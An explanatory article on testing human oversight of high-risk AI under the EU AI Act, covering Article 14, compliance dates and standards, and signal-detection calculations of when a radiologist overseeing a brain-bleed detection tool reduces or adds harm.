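# Testing Whether Human Oversight of High-Risk AI Systems Works

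## What human oversight is and what the law requires of it

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to monitor the system in use and intervene to reduce the risks it poses. Lawmakers require it for software that helps decide matters in which a mistake can do serious harm, such as a diagnosis, a loan, a job application or an identification by the police. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the European Union's AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI worldwide. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and reserves its strictest product requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems.

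*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its account of oversight with a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding inside the skull. The tool analyses a CT scan of the head and produces an AI output, which consists of highlighted suspicious regions and a probability that the patient has an acute haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the scan alongside this output and decides what the report will say. If the tool has flagged a harmless calcification, and she removes the finding and writes that there is no bleed, that is an override. She is also the overseer if the hospital has given her the job of watching for the tool's mistakes and stepping in.

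Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to designate people, train them and give the role a place in its structure. A doctor who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful, but the hospital can't count on it happening again.

The radiologist can fail in two ways. She may go along with the tool when it misses a bleed, so that the patient goes untreated, or she may overrule it when it is right, in which case the hospital would have done better without her intervention. Possible harms also include delayed diagnoses and unnecessary procedures. A human overseer brings errors as well as judgment, so nobody can assume that oversight is beneficial.

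Besides the radiologist, two organisations are involved in oversight, and the Act divides the work between them. The provider is the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the hospital, which uses the tool under its own authority.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Act's main provision on human oversight is Article 14. (The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after a round of amendments to the Act, and marks no change to this article.)

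Paragraph 1 is a design rule. Providers must build high-risk AI systems, interface included, so that people can effectively oversee them during use.

Paragraph 2 gives the purpose. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do so under two conditions of use: the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The annotations in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* supply the Act's definitions. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which ordinary human behaviour could lead to. A hospital that ran a tool for adults on the scans of small children might be an example. The paragraph adds that oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk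 systems, so the radiologist stands near the end of a line of safeguards and deals with whatever the earlier ones let through. (The Act's rules on this residual risk are in Article 9.)

Paragraph 3 divides oversight measures into two types and allows either or both. Providers build some measures into the system where this is technically feasible, such as a display of the tool's uncertainty or a switch that hides the highlighting. Deployers carry out others, such as having a second radiologist read certain scans, but the provider must identify these measures before it puts the tool on the market. All measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

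Paragraph 4 is the longest and the most concrete. Providers must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Our radiologist might need to know that the tool does badly on scans blurred by movement.
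- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system.
- (c) interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.7 may or may not mean that seven in ten such patients have a bleed.
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a scan reader, a safe state could simply be that every scan goes back into the ordinary queue.

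Item (b) is devoted to automation bias, which the Act stresses for systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions people then take, as the radiologist's system does. The item requires awareness of the bias, but a doctor who knows about over-reliance can still sign off a wrong reading at the end of a long shift.

Paragraph 5 covers only remote biometric identification, which is roughly the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. If a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in these settings can seriously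 harm someone.

This is the only place where Article 14 sets a number, and it is the number of people who must check. The paragraph sets no figure for how many false matches those two people should stop. Adding a second checker also doesn't automatically add a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues worked through the example of a hiring system with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that the division of responsibility between them would become unclear.

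Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, lists assigning competent oversight among the deployer's main duties, along with telling people that a decision about them involves AI. Authority may be the requirement that hospitals most easily overlook. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to contradict the tool lacks the authority to override it.

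### Which systems, and from when

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most stand-alone systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the two current start dates.

From 2 December 2027, the requirements apply to the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses: recruitment and the management of workers, creditworthiness, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. From 2 August 2028, they apply to Annex I systems, meaning AI that is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one. This group includes medical devices, toys and lifts, so the later date would normally apply to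 the head-scan tool.

Older systems get even more time. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026), a law-firm note, a high-risk system that reaches the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. As a result, nobody can yet study how overseers perform under a binding Article 14. The existing evidence comes from oversight that organisations set up for other reasons, or that researchers set up to study it.

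It can be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in three documents in May 2026, several months after the deadline. Legal 500 reports that the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November. The draft covers only classification, so it doesn't tell a hospital what adequate oversight looks like. Guidance on how to comply is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

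Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a person check every result. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission takes the view that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if people are involved in its use. What counts is the purpose the provider intends for it, and adding a reviewer doesn't change that.

Article 6(3), however, exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work and don't profile people. The exemption depends on what the software does, though the kind of human involvement may help to show that its work is narrow or preparatory. In hiring, the draft treats software that extracts data from CVs as exempt and software that ranks applicants as high-risk.

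This seems logical even apart from the law. Lowering a system's risk class just because it has a human reviewer would mean taking for granted that the reviewer is effective, and Article 14 exists because someone has to ensure that.

### Approving an output and correcting a process

People tend to use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase conflates two causal positions, which they separate by asking whether the process would still produce a decision without the person.

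A person is in the loop if the process can't finish without a human contribution. Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. If the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override its output, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch.

An older scale of automation levels shows how easily one can miss the difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto. It places a computer that carries out its suggestion if the human approves just one step below a computer that allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Yet when the human is distracted, the first computer carries out none of its suggestions, while the second carries out all of them.

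By this test, a mandatory sign-off, such as a radiologist's signature on every report, is always a gate, however routine it has become. Baum and Laux point out that a gate may still provide no oversight, because someone who clicks "approve" on every output is necessary to the process but corrects nothing. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt the same distinction and draw the same conclusion about routine approvals.

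An overseer who watches attentively and lets a correct output pass has not changed that output, but she is still doing her job, because she would have stopped a bad one. From the outside, she looks the same as an overseer who has stopped paying attention. This makes oversight hard to measure, because when the AI is mostly right, a good overseer mostly leaves its outputs alone.

Baum and Laux use the distinction to compare two EU laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the decision chain, and a perfunctory gate can satisfy that requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the system, which Baum and Laux take to mean a switch that somebody is prepared and able to use. They conclude that a good on-the-loop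 arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the in-the-loop arrangement that Article 22 appears to call for.

This is a persuasive account of what oversight is for, but it fits Article 14 less neatly (and Baum and Laux say that explicating the Act's own terms isn't their aim). The two-person check in paragraph 5 is a gate by their own test, at least if the deployer's action counts as part of the process, because no action follows without the two confirmations. Paragraph 4(b) also refers to people who make decisions based on AI recommendations, and they are gates as well. The Act seems to call for both gates and oversight in Baum and Laux's sense, sometimes from the same person.

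Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, as the radiologist does when she produces the report and also watches for the tool's mistakes. But the roles conflict, because someone who is part of the process becomes familiar with it, loses distance from it, and is more prone to automation bias. Where a hospital can't afford a separate overseer, they suggest either putting an independent check at a higher level of the organisation or designing the system to show where the operator's judgment disagrees with an independent benchmark.

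An overseer can also lose distance from the system gradually. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. She is on the loop because she can override the system's priorities and adjust its alarms. But after long use, the system's predictions have shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger, which she relies on when she overrides it. If the system has a blind spot, she may now share it, and no amount of authority or attention would help her see it.

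### What counts as effective

Having a switch in place does not guarantee that oversight reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its result, "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms arising from the system operations". The twenty researchers, from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, developed their framework out of a 2025 seminar.

Both the likelihood and the severity of harm matter under that definition. An overseer who catches many trivial mistakes but misses the rare fatal one has lowered the likelihood of harm but hardly reduced its severity. The definition leaves open whether the reduction is relative to the AI alone, the doctor alone, or some other arrangement, and a figure for effectiveness is meaningless until someone specifies that baseline.

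Gaube and colleagues then describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, in which the radiologist takes over when the tool fails outright or gets a scan it can't handle. She needs to know what is going on, but she doesn't need better judgment than the tool, because its failure is obvious.

Error detection is harder. The tool produces a wrong output that looks normal, and the radiologist has to recognise the error and decide whether to override the output. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether she can detect it, and whether the available intervention helps.

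The most demanding standard is called synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The radiologist must reject the wrong outputs and also accept the correct ones, so that her interventions don't cause new harm.

A hospital can manage handover perfectly and fail at the other two, so it matters which of the three a law requires. Article 14 doesn't specify. The stop button in paragraph 4(e) relates to handover, and the power to override in 4(d) relates to error detection. The article does not require the doctor and the tool together to outperform the tool alone.

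Much of this happens away from the individual scan, so Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a person halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they cause harm, as when the radiologist corrects one patient's report. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together and change the system or the way the hospital uses it. A clinical safety officer might notice that the tool's performance has drifted over several months, and a committee might then limit it to certain groups of patients. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts. For instance, a compliance officer could use patient reports to require the developer to retrain the model.

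A problem found at one layer of oversight may need to be fixed at another. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can correct each report, but she can't retrain the model, so she has to tell someone who can get it retrained. Other problems are visible only from a higher layer. For example, no single scan will show that the tool misses slightly more bleeds in one group of patients than in another.

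In each layer, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, they add, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible given the time, effort and cost. Compared with these preconditions, the five abilities in paragraph 4 look strong on understanding and controls, but they don't cover time, workload or willingness unless words like "properly" and "duly" are read to include them.

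The framework helps people think about and describe oversight, but it is not evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in was useful because it revealed dependencies and unclear responsibilities that people might otherwise have overlooked. However, they did not measure whether any overseer in those four fields had prevented harm.

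### Abilities and outcomes

The two central paragraphs of Article 14 differ in the same way. Paragraph 2 sets an outcome as the aim, that oversight should prevent or minimise harm, while paragraph 4 requires that overseers be given a set of abilities. Even the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 describes what people *can* do with the system.

Two hospitals could have the same head-scan tool, training course and stop button, yet differ in how well their radiologists oversee the tool. At the first, the radiologists catch most of the bleeds that the tool misses. At the second, they have forty seconds per scan, the tool is nearly always right, and they have gradually come to agree with it. The radiologists at both hospitals understand the tool's limits, know what automation bias is, can read the score and are free to override it, so an inspector who went through the list in Article 14(4) would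 have trouble telling the hospitals apart. Article 14 doesn't specify how much time a doctor needs, though one could argue that a doctor with forty seconds isn't "enabled" to detect anything.

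## How to calculate whether an overseer reduces harm

To tell the two hospitals apart, an inspector would have to count what the radiologists do both when the tool is wrong and when it is right. The obvious figures, such as how many errors they caught or how often they overrode the tool, can mislead. It helps to know first what an overseer needs to reduce harm at all, and then how her successes and mistakes add up.

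### Four conditions on the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and propose four conditions a person must meet to do that: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or if the organisation routinely ignores their objections. Causal power can also be weak. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that a person may have full authority to override every decision and still have little effect on the outcome.

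An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough to recognize that a risk is imminent and to tell which action would avert it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge. But if she has only a few seconds after a warning to work out what is wrong, she may not know whether to press the stop button, even if the button works.

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and follow through. The job itself can undermine her self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't help but let her mind wander.

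Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks fitting intentions. In a milder case, a hiring manager who must invite only the strongest candidates and also watch for unfairness may hesitate to correct unfairness when the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

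On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A radiologist who cannot overrule the tool is therefore not morally responsible for its mistakes, regardless of her job description. Article 14 barely addresses the remaining condition, fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to the Act's focus on what people do.

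The four conditions help explain why oversight fails, but they are less useful for deciding whether it succeeds, because their definitions rely on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. A radiologist could meet all four conditions to a considerable degree and still wrongly overrule the tool so often that patients are worse off. Her epistemic access might then fairly be called insufficient, but we would only know that from the results. Like Gaube and colleagues, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) looks directly at results.

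### Catching errors as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. It proposes studying this with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for decisions based on noisy evidence.

Suppose that each of the tool's outputs is either correct or wrong and that the radiologist either accepts or overrides it. Two rates then describe her performance. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides. The false override rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. (The letters come from "hits" and "false alarms".)

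Neither rate means much without the other. For example, an overseer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. A test made up entirely of wrong outputs therefore can't show whether someone is good at spotting errors or just rejects a lot. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such one-sided testing as surprisingly common in psychology. Calculating either rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. That can be difficult in medicine, and for unfairness it requires first choosing a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues note.

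The theory also explains where H and F come from. Each output makes the radiologist suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs usually arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but a correct output on a blurred scan may look odd, and a missed bleed may look normal. Her suspicion therefore follows two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong outputs and one for correct ones. She overrides an output when her suspicion passes a cutoff.

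Her performance therefore depends on two things. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves, or how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is where she puts the cutoff, or how much evidence she needs before she overrides. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

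Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. So z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below the average, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(3%) is about −1.88. Excel calculates z with NORM.S.INV.

Take a radiologist who catches 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. Since z(60%) is 0.25, her d′ is 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13, and her c is −0.5 × (0.25 − 1.88) = 0.81. A d′ of zero would mean that she couldn't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. A c of zero would put her cutoff halfway between the two curves, so a positive value means that she needs fairly strong evidence before she steps in. (The formula in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lacks the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so it is worth checking which version an author uses.)

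The formulas assume that the two curves have the same width, which is often untrue of real data. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. If a radiologist catches all 25 errors in a test, the usual fix is to count 24.5 instead, which gives a rate of 98%. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) covers the calculations in more detail.

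Separating d′ from c matters because problems with each call for different remedies. If the radiologist can't tell good outputs from bad, she may need more time, better information or training. If she can tell but rarely acts, the cause may lie in her instructions or incentives. For example, Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let some errors pass because they fear they couldn't explain the override well enough.

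An accuracy score can hide a change in the criterion. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those working without AI. People who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, didn't differ significantly from the unaided group. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

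The "signal" in this experiment was a theme in a word puzzle, not an error by the AI. The result shows that an interface can shift people's criterion without changing their accuracy, but it does not show that recommendations make overseers miss more AI errors. Benk and Miller also report that knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion, and conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. That conclusion seems too strong because they recruited lay participants online.

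### Ten thousand scans

Suppose the tool reads 10,000 scans and is wrong on 4% of them, giving 400 wrong outputs and 9,600 correct ones. The radiologist, who has a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 3%, reviews them all.

The overseer catches 240 of the tool's 400 errors and misses 160. She also overrides 3% of its 9,600 correct outputs, which adds 288 errors. The hospital ends up with 160 + 288 = 448 wrong decisions, compared with 400 if it had used the tool alone.

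This happens because there are 24 correct outputs for every wrong one. The overseer catches most of the errors and misjudges only 3 in 100 of the correct outputs, but that small share is still a large number.

But wrong decisions don't all do the same harm. Suppose the tool's errors are mostly missed bleeds, while most of the radiologist's false overrides only send a healthy patient for another scan. If we count a false override as one unit of harm and an uncorrected tool error as five, the tool alone causes 400 × 5 = 2,000 units. With the radiologist, the total is 160 × 5 + 288 = 1,088 units. She therefore increases the number of errors by 12% but reduces the harm by 46%.

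Whether she is a good safeguard therefore depends on the ratio of five to one, which doesn't come from observing her. Before anyone can say whether oversight works, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed bleed. A hospital that reports only error counts in effect treats the two errors as equally bad.

Her override rate, 528 out of 10,000, would not have shown whether she reduced harm either, because an overseer who does much more good or much more harm can have the same rate.

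### The break-even rule

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, let m be the harm from a missed error, and let k be the harm from a false override. The average harm per decision is:

- without the overseer: e × m
- with the overseer: e × (1 − H) × m + (1 − e) × F × k

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the harm that she prevents, e × H × m, minus the harm that she adds, (1 − e) × F × k. Oversight helps when the difference is positive, which we can rearrange as:

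H/F > (1 − e)/e × k/m

The left side is how many times more likely the radiologist is to override a wrong output than a correct one, which is 60/3 = 20. On the right, (1 − e)/e is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, which is 24, and k/m is the harm from overriding a correct output divided by the harm from accepting a wrong one, which is 1/5. Her ratio of 20 exceeds the resulting threshold of 24/5 = 4.8. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 24 and she would fall short, as the count of 448 errors showed.

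The rule also shows why good sensitivity isn't enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people taking a memory test, one with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, the other with 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling the items apart. If they oversaw our 10,000 scans, the first would reduce the harm from the tool's 2,000 units to 1,856, while the second would raise it to 4,840 despite catching 98% of the errors.

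The person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a criterion of exactly zero, which psychologists call unbiased, but she barely improves on the tool. Our radiologist is only slightly more sensitive, yet cuts the harm almost in half. When errors are rare, an overseer should need strong evidence before stepping in.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the formula for how strong the evidence of an error must be to justify an override. The paper covers people looking for a rare event such as a malfunction, but we can treat a wrong AI output as the event. The best policy is then to override whenever the evidence the overseer sees is more than (1 − e)/e × k/m times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a correct one.

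This is the right-hand side of the break-even rule, applied to the borderline case instead of the average one. An overseer can pass the break-even test on average and still do much worse than she could, because her clear catches offset many doubtful overrides.

### When the tool gets better

Now suppose the provider improves the tool so that it is wrong on only 1% of scans. The radiologist, working exactly as before, catches 60 of the 100 errors, misses 40, and wrongly overrides 297 of the 9,900 correct outputs. The tool alone would cause 500 units of harm, and with her the total is 497.

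Her ratio is still 20, but the threshold has risen to 99/5 = 19.8, so she is now almost useless even though she is no worse at her job. A difference of three units is also too small to detect, because false overrides would vary by about 17 either way by chance from one batch of 10,000 scans to the next.

She could do better by overriding less readily. If her sensitivity stays at 2.13 and she moves her criterion to the best position for the new error rate, her detection rate would be about 37% and her false override rate about 0.7% under the bell-curve model.

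| | AI errors | Caught | False overrides | Wrong decisions | Harm, AI alone | Harm with overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 4% | 400 | 240 | 288 | 448 | 2,000 | 1,088 |
| AI wrong in 1%, same overseer | 100 | 60 | 297 | 337 | 500 | 497 |
| AI wrong in 1%, more cautious overseer | 100 | 37 | 68 | 131 | 500 | 383 |

This overseer prevents more harm by catching fewer errors. An auditor who looked only at her detection rate would see it drop from 60% to 37% and probably conclude that oversight had got worse. A rule requiring every overseer to catch at least half of the errors would push her to prevent less harm.

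It's unclear how she would find the right criterion in practice. She would need to know the tool's current error rate on her own patients and get feedback on her overrides, which many overseers never receive. The calculation also assumes that an improved tool leaves her sensitivity unchanged. That may be optimistic, since the remaining errors could well be the hardest to see, and Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias becomes especially likely when a system works reliably.

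### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that every justified override leads to the right decision. This is true if the only possible answers are "bleed" and "no bleed", because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. If the radiologist also has to say where the bleed is or what kind it is, she can replace one wrong answer with another.

If only 70% of her justified overrides end in the right decision, and the others do as much harm as the original error, she removes 168 errors instead of 240, and the total harm is 1,448 units instead of 1,088. The break-even rule must then use 0.7 × H in place of H, which lowers her ratio from 20 to 14. That ratio is still high enough for her to reduce harm when the tool is wrong in 4% of cases, but not when it is wrong in 1%.

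The example also treats all missed errors as equally severe. Suppose 40 of the 400 errors are large bleeds that do 32 units of harm each, and the other 360 are small ones that do 2 units each. The errors' total harm is still 2,000 units. One radiologist catches all the large bleeds and 200 of the small ones, while a colleague catches 240 small ones and none of the large. Both have a detection rate of 60%, and both make 288 false overrides. The resulting harm is 608 units for the first radiologist and 1,808 for the colleague.

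The detection rate has to be weighted by harm, so that H is the share of the harm from the AI's errors that the overseer prevents. This requires recording how serious each missed error was as well as how many there were. The detection rate for the worst errors is hard to estimate precisely because they are usually rare. A study with 400 errors may contain only two or three that could kill someone.

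Finally, the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. With 400 independent errors, we could estimate a detection rate of 60% to within about 5 percentage points, and with 25, to within about 19. But AI errors often have a common cause. A new scanner may cause the tool to make 100 similar errors in a week, and the radiologist will probably notice either most of them or hardly any. A researcher who counted those errors as 100 separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident in the estimate. The expected harm is the same as long as H and F hold on average, but the result for any one hospital could be much better or much worse.

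The radiologist's mistakes can also coincide with the tool's. Douer and Meyer treat the person and the system as two detectors and note that their information can't be perfectly correlated, or one of them would be redundant. If the same blurred scans mislead both, the radiologist will do worst on the cases where the hospital needs her to correct the tool. Measuring her general skill at reading scans won't reveal this, so H has to be estimated from cases the tool gets wrong.

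Dependence between cases can also let her prevent more harm. If she reports the first few errors from the new scanner and the hospital fixes the problem, she prevents errors in scans that she never sees. A calculation that scores each case separately leaves out those prevented errors.

### Compared with what?

So far the comparator has been the AI alone. This is the natural choice for measuring what the overseer contributes, and it can be easy to calculate if the hospital records each output before anyone changes it.

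A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would want to compare it with radiologists working alone. Suppose that, without the tool, they would make 700 wrong decisions in 10,000 scans. The hospital could then truthfully report that the new arrangement, which produces 448 errors, has reduced errors by 36%. All of that improvement comes from the tool, which would have made only 400 errors unsupervised. The 36% is therefore not evidence of good oversight, at least by the number of errors, because oversight added 48.

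Gaube and colleagues' standard of synergy requires radiologists using the tool to do better than either the radiologists or the tool alone. Whether the combination meets this standard can depend on how one counts mistakes. It makes 448 wrong decisions, which is fewer than the radiologists alone but more than the tool alone, so it fails on a simple count. If mistakes are weighted by harm, the combination does better than the tool, but whether it does better than the radiologists depends on what kinds of mistakes they make on their own.

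Comparing against the AI alone can also be unfair. A provider that expects a radiologist to check every result may set the tool to flag anything remotely suspicious, because she can dismiss the false alarms. Testing the tool without her at those settings would exaggerate her benefit, because it would do badly and nobody would use it that way. A fairer comparison would use the settings the provider would choose for unsupervised use.

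If a hospital will have an overseer anyway, perhaps because the law requires one, the useful comparison is between oversight designs. For example, the hospital might compare one radiologist with two, or reviewing every scan with reviewing only some.

Measuring an overseer's influence doesn't remove the need for a comparator. Douer and Meyer define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about her choices that remains once we know what the system recommended. It is 0 if the recommendation completely determines her choices, and 1 if her choices are unrelated to it. This is a reasonable way to detect an overseer who just follows the recommendations, but one who tossed a coin to decide would score 1.

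In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it, so they had more influence than they would have had if they had used it optimally. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person who works with a far superior system will contribute little to the outcome, even in a formally important role.

### Time and workload

An override prevents harm only if it comes soon enough. If the radiologist spots a missed bleed the next morning, the patient may already have been harmed. Gaube and colleagues point out that the delay between a warning sign and the failure that follows limits what an overseer can do. The simplest adjustment is to count an error as caught only if it is corrected before it causes harm. If a quarter of her 240 catches come too late to help, her effective detection rate is 45% and the total harm rises to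 1,388 units. A study should therefore record how long each intervention took and how long the overseer had.

Checking also takes time that she could spend on something else. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per case on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. Over 10,000 cases, that difference would add about 54 hours of work.

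We can add the harm from delaying other patients' care to the calculation. When the tool is wrong in 4% of cases, the radiologist prevents 912 units of harm in 10,000 scans, or about 0.09 units per scan. If the delay from each check does more harm than that, the hospital would be better off without the checks. At an error rate of 1%, the benefit is 0.0003 units per scan, and almost any delay would cancel it out.

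Sending the overseer only some of the cases reduces her workload, and Sterz and colleagues list this among the design features that can help her. Suppose that the improved tool makes 100 errors and that half of them fall among the 1,000 scans on which it is least certain. The error rate in that group is 5%, so the break-even threshold falls from 19.8 to 3.8. If the radiologist reviews only those scans, at her original rates of 60% and 3%, she catches 30 errors and makes about 29 false overrides. The total harm is about 379 units, compared with 497 when she reviews all 10,000. This assumes that her rates would stay the same, which may be wrong because scans that are difficult for the tool may also be difficult for her.

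## Checklists, standards and documents as evidence of oversight

An inspector will rarely have the counts that such calculations need. Providers and hospitals can supply documents much more easily, and the AI Act requires many of them. The provider must write technical documentation that assesses what human oversight the system needs, and instructions for use that describe the oversight measures to the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the documentation also covers the system's foreseeable risks and its expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people. The hospital keeps its own records, such as a list of the radiologists it has made overseers and training attendance records.

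### Assessment before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Under Article 43, in the version that the EU adopted in 2024, the route depends on the type of system:

- For most Annex III systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It compares its own quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and no outside body takes part.
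- For biometric systems, the provider may do the same only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has issued in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.
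- For AI in products that already come under certain EU product laws, the provider follows the procedure in those laws, with the AI Act's requirements added. The head-scan tool would normally go to a notified body, because a medical device is high-risk under the Act only if medical device law already requires an outside assessment.

A notified body can ask for more evidence, and it can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Nobody has that role for a program that ranks job applicants, so the program can reach the market based on documents that only its provider has assessed.

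Even a strict assessment can't cover everything that matters, because the notified body examines the head-scan tool before any hospital has bought it. It can confirm that a radiologist will be able to hide the highlighting, but not that her hospital will give her time to look at the scan without it. The provider needs a new assessment if the tool is substantially modified, but a hospital can halve the reading time per scan without one.

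### The standards for human oversight

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) lists the standards that the bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing for the AI Act.

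The one on human oversight has the number prEN 18229-3. The German standards body published its edition of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and DIN lists a public enquiry period that ran until 7 October. The text was therefore still a draft that autumn, and providers could not yet rely on it for the presumption. (Older guidance refers to prEN 18229-1, because the standards bodies first planned a single part on logging, transparency and human oversight, as ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a listing by the Serbian standards institute, records.)

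The missing standards matter most for biometrics, where they determine who does the assessment. Until they exist, a provider of face recognition software needs an outside body to do it, unless the Commission issues specifications instead. Once the full set is in place, the provider could do the assessment itself.

The draft's table of contents lists clauses on how much time the overseer has to react, on overload, and on situations where nobody could intervene in real time, none of which appear in Article 14(4). Two more clauses cover automation bias, one about awareness and the other about testing. They share a single page with the start of the next topic, so they are probably too short to prescribe a detailed experiment. The clauses on remote biometric identification take up about three pages.

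According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI's entry for the same draft, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It also has clauses on measures that deployers carry out, but deployers' arrangements, such as a hospital's staffing plan, are not its main subject.

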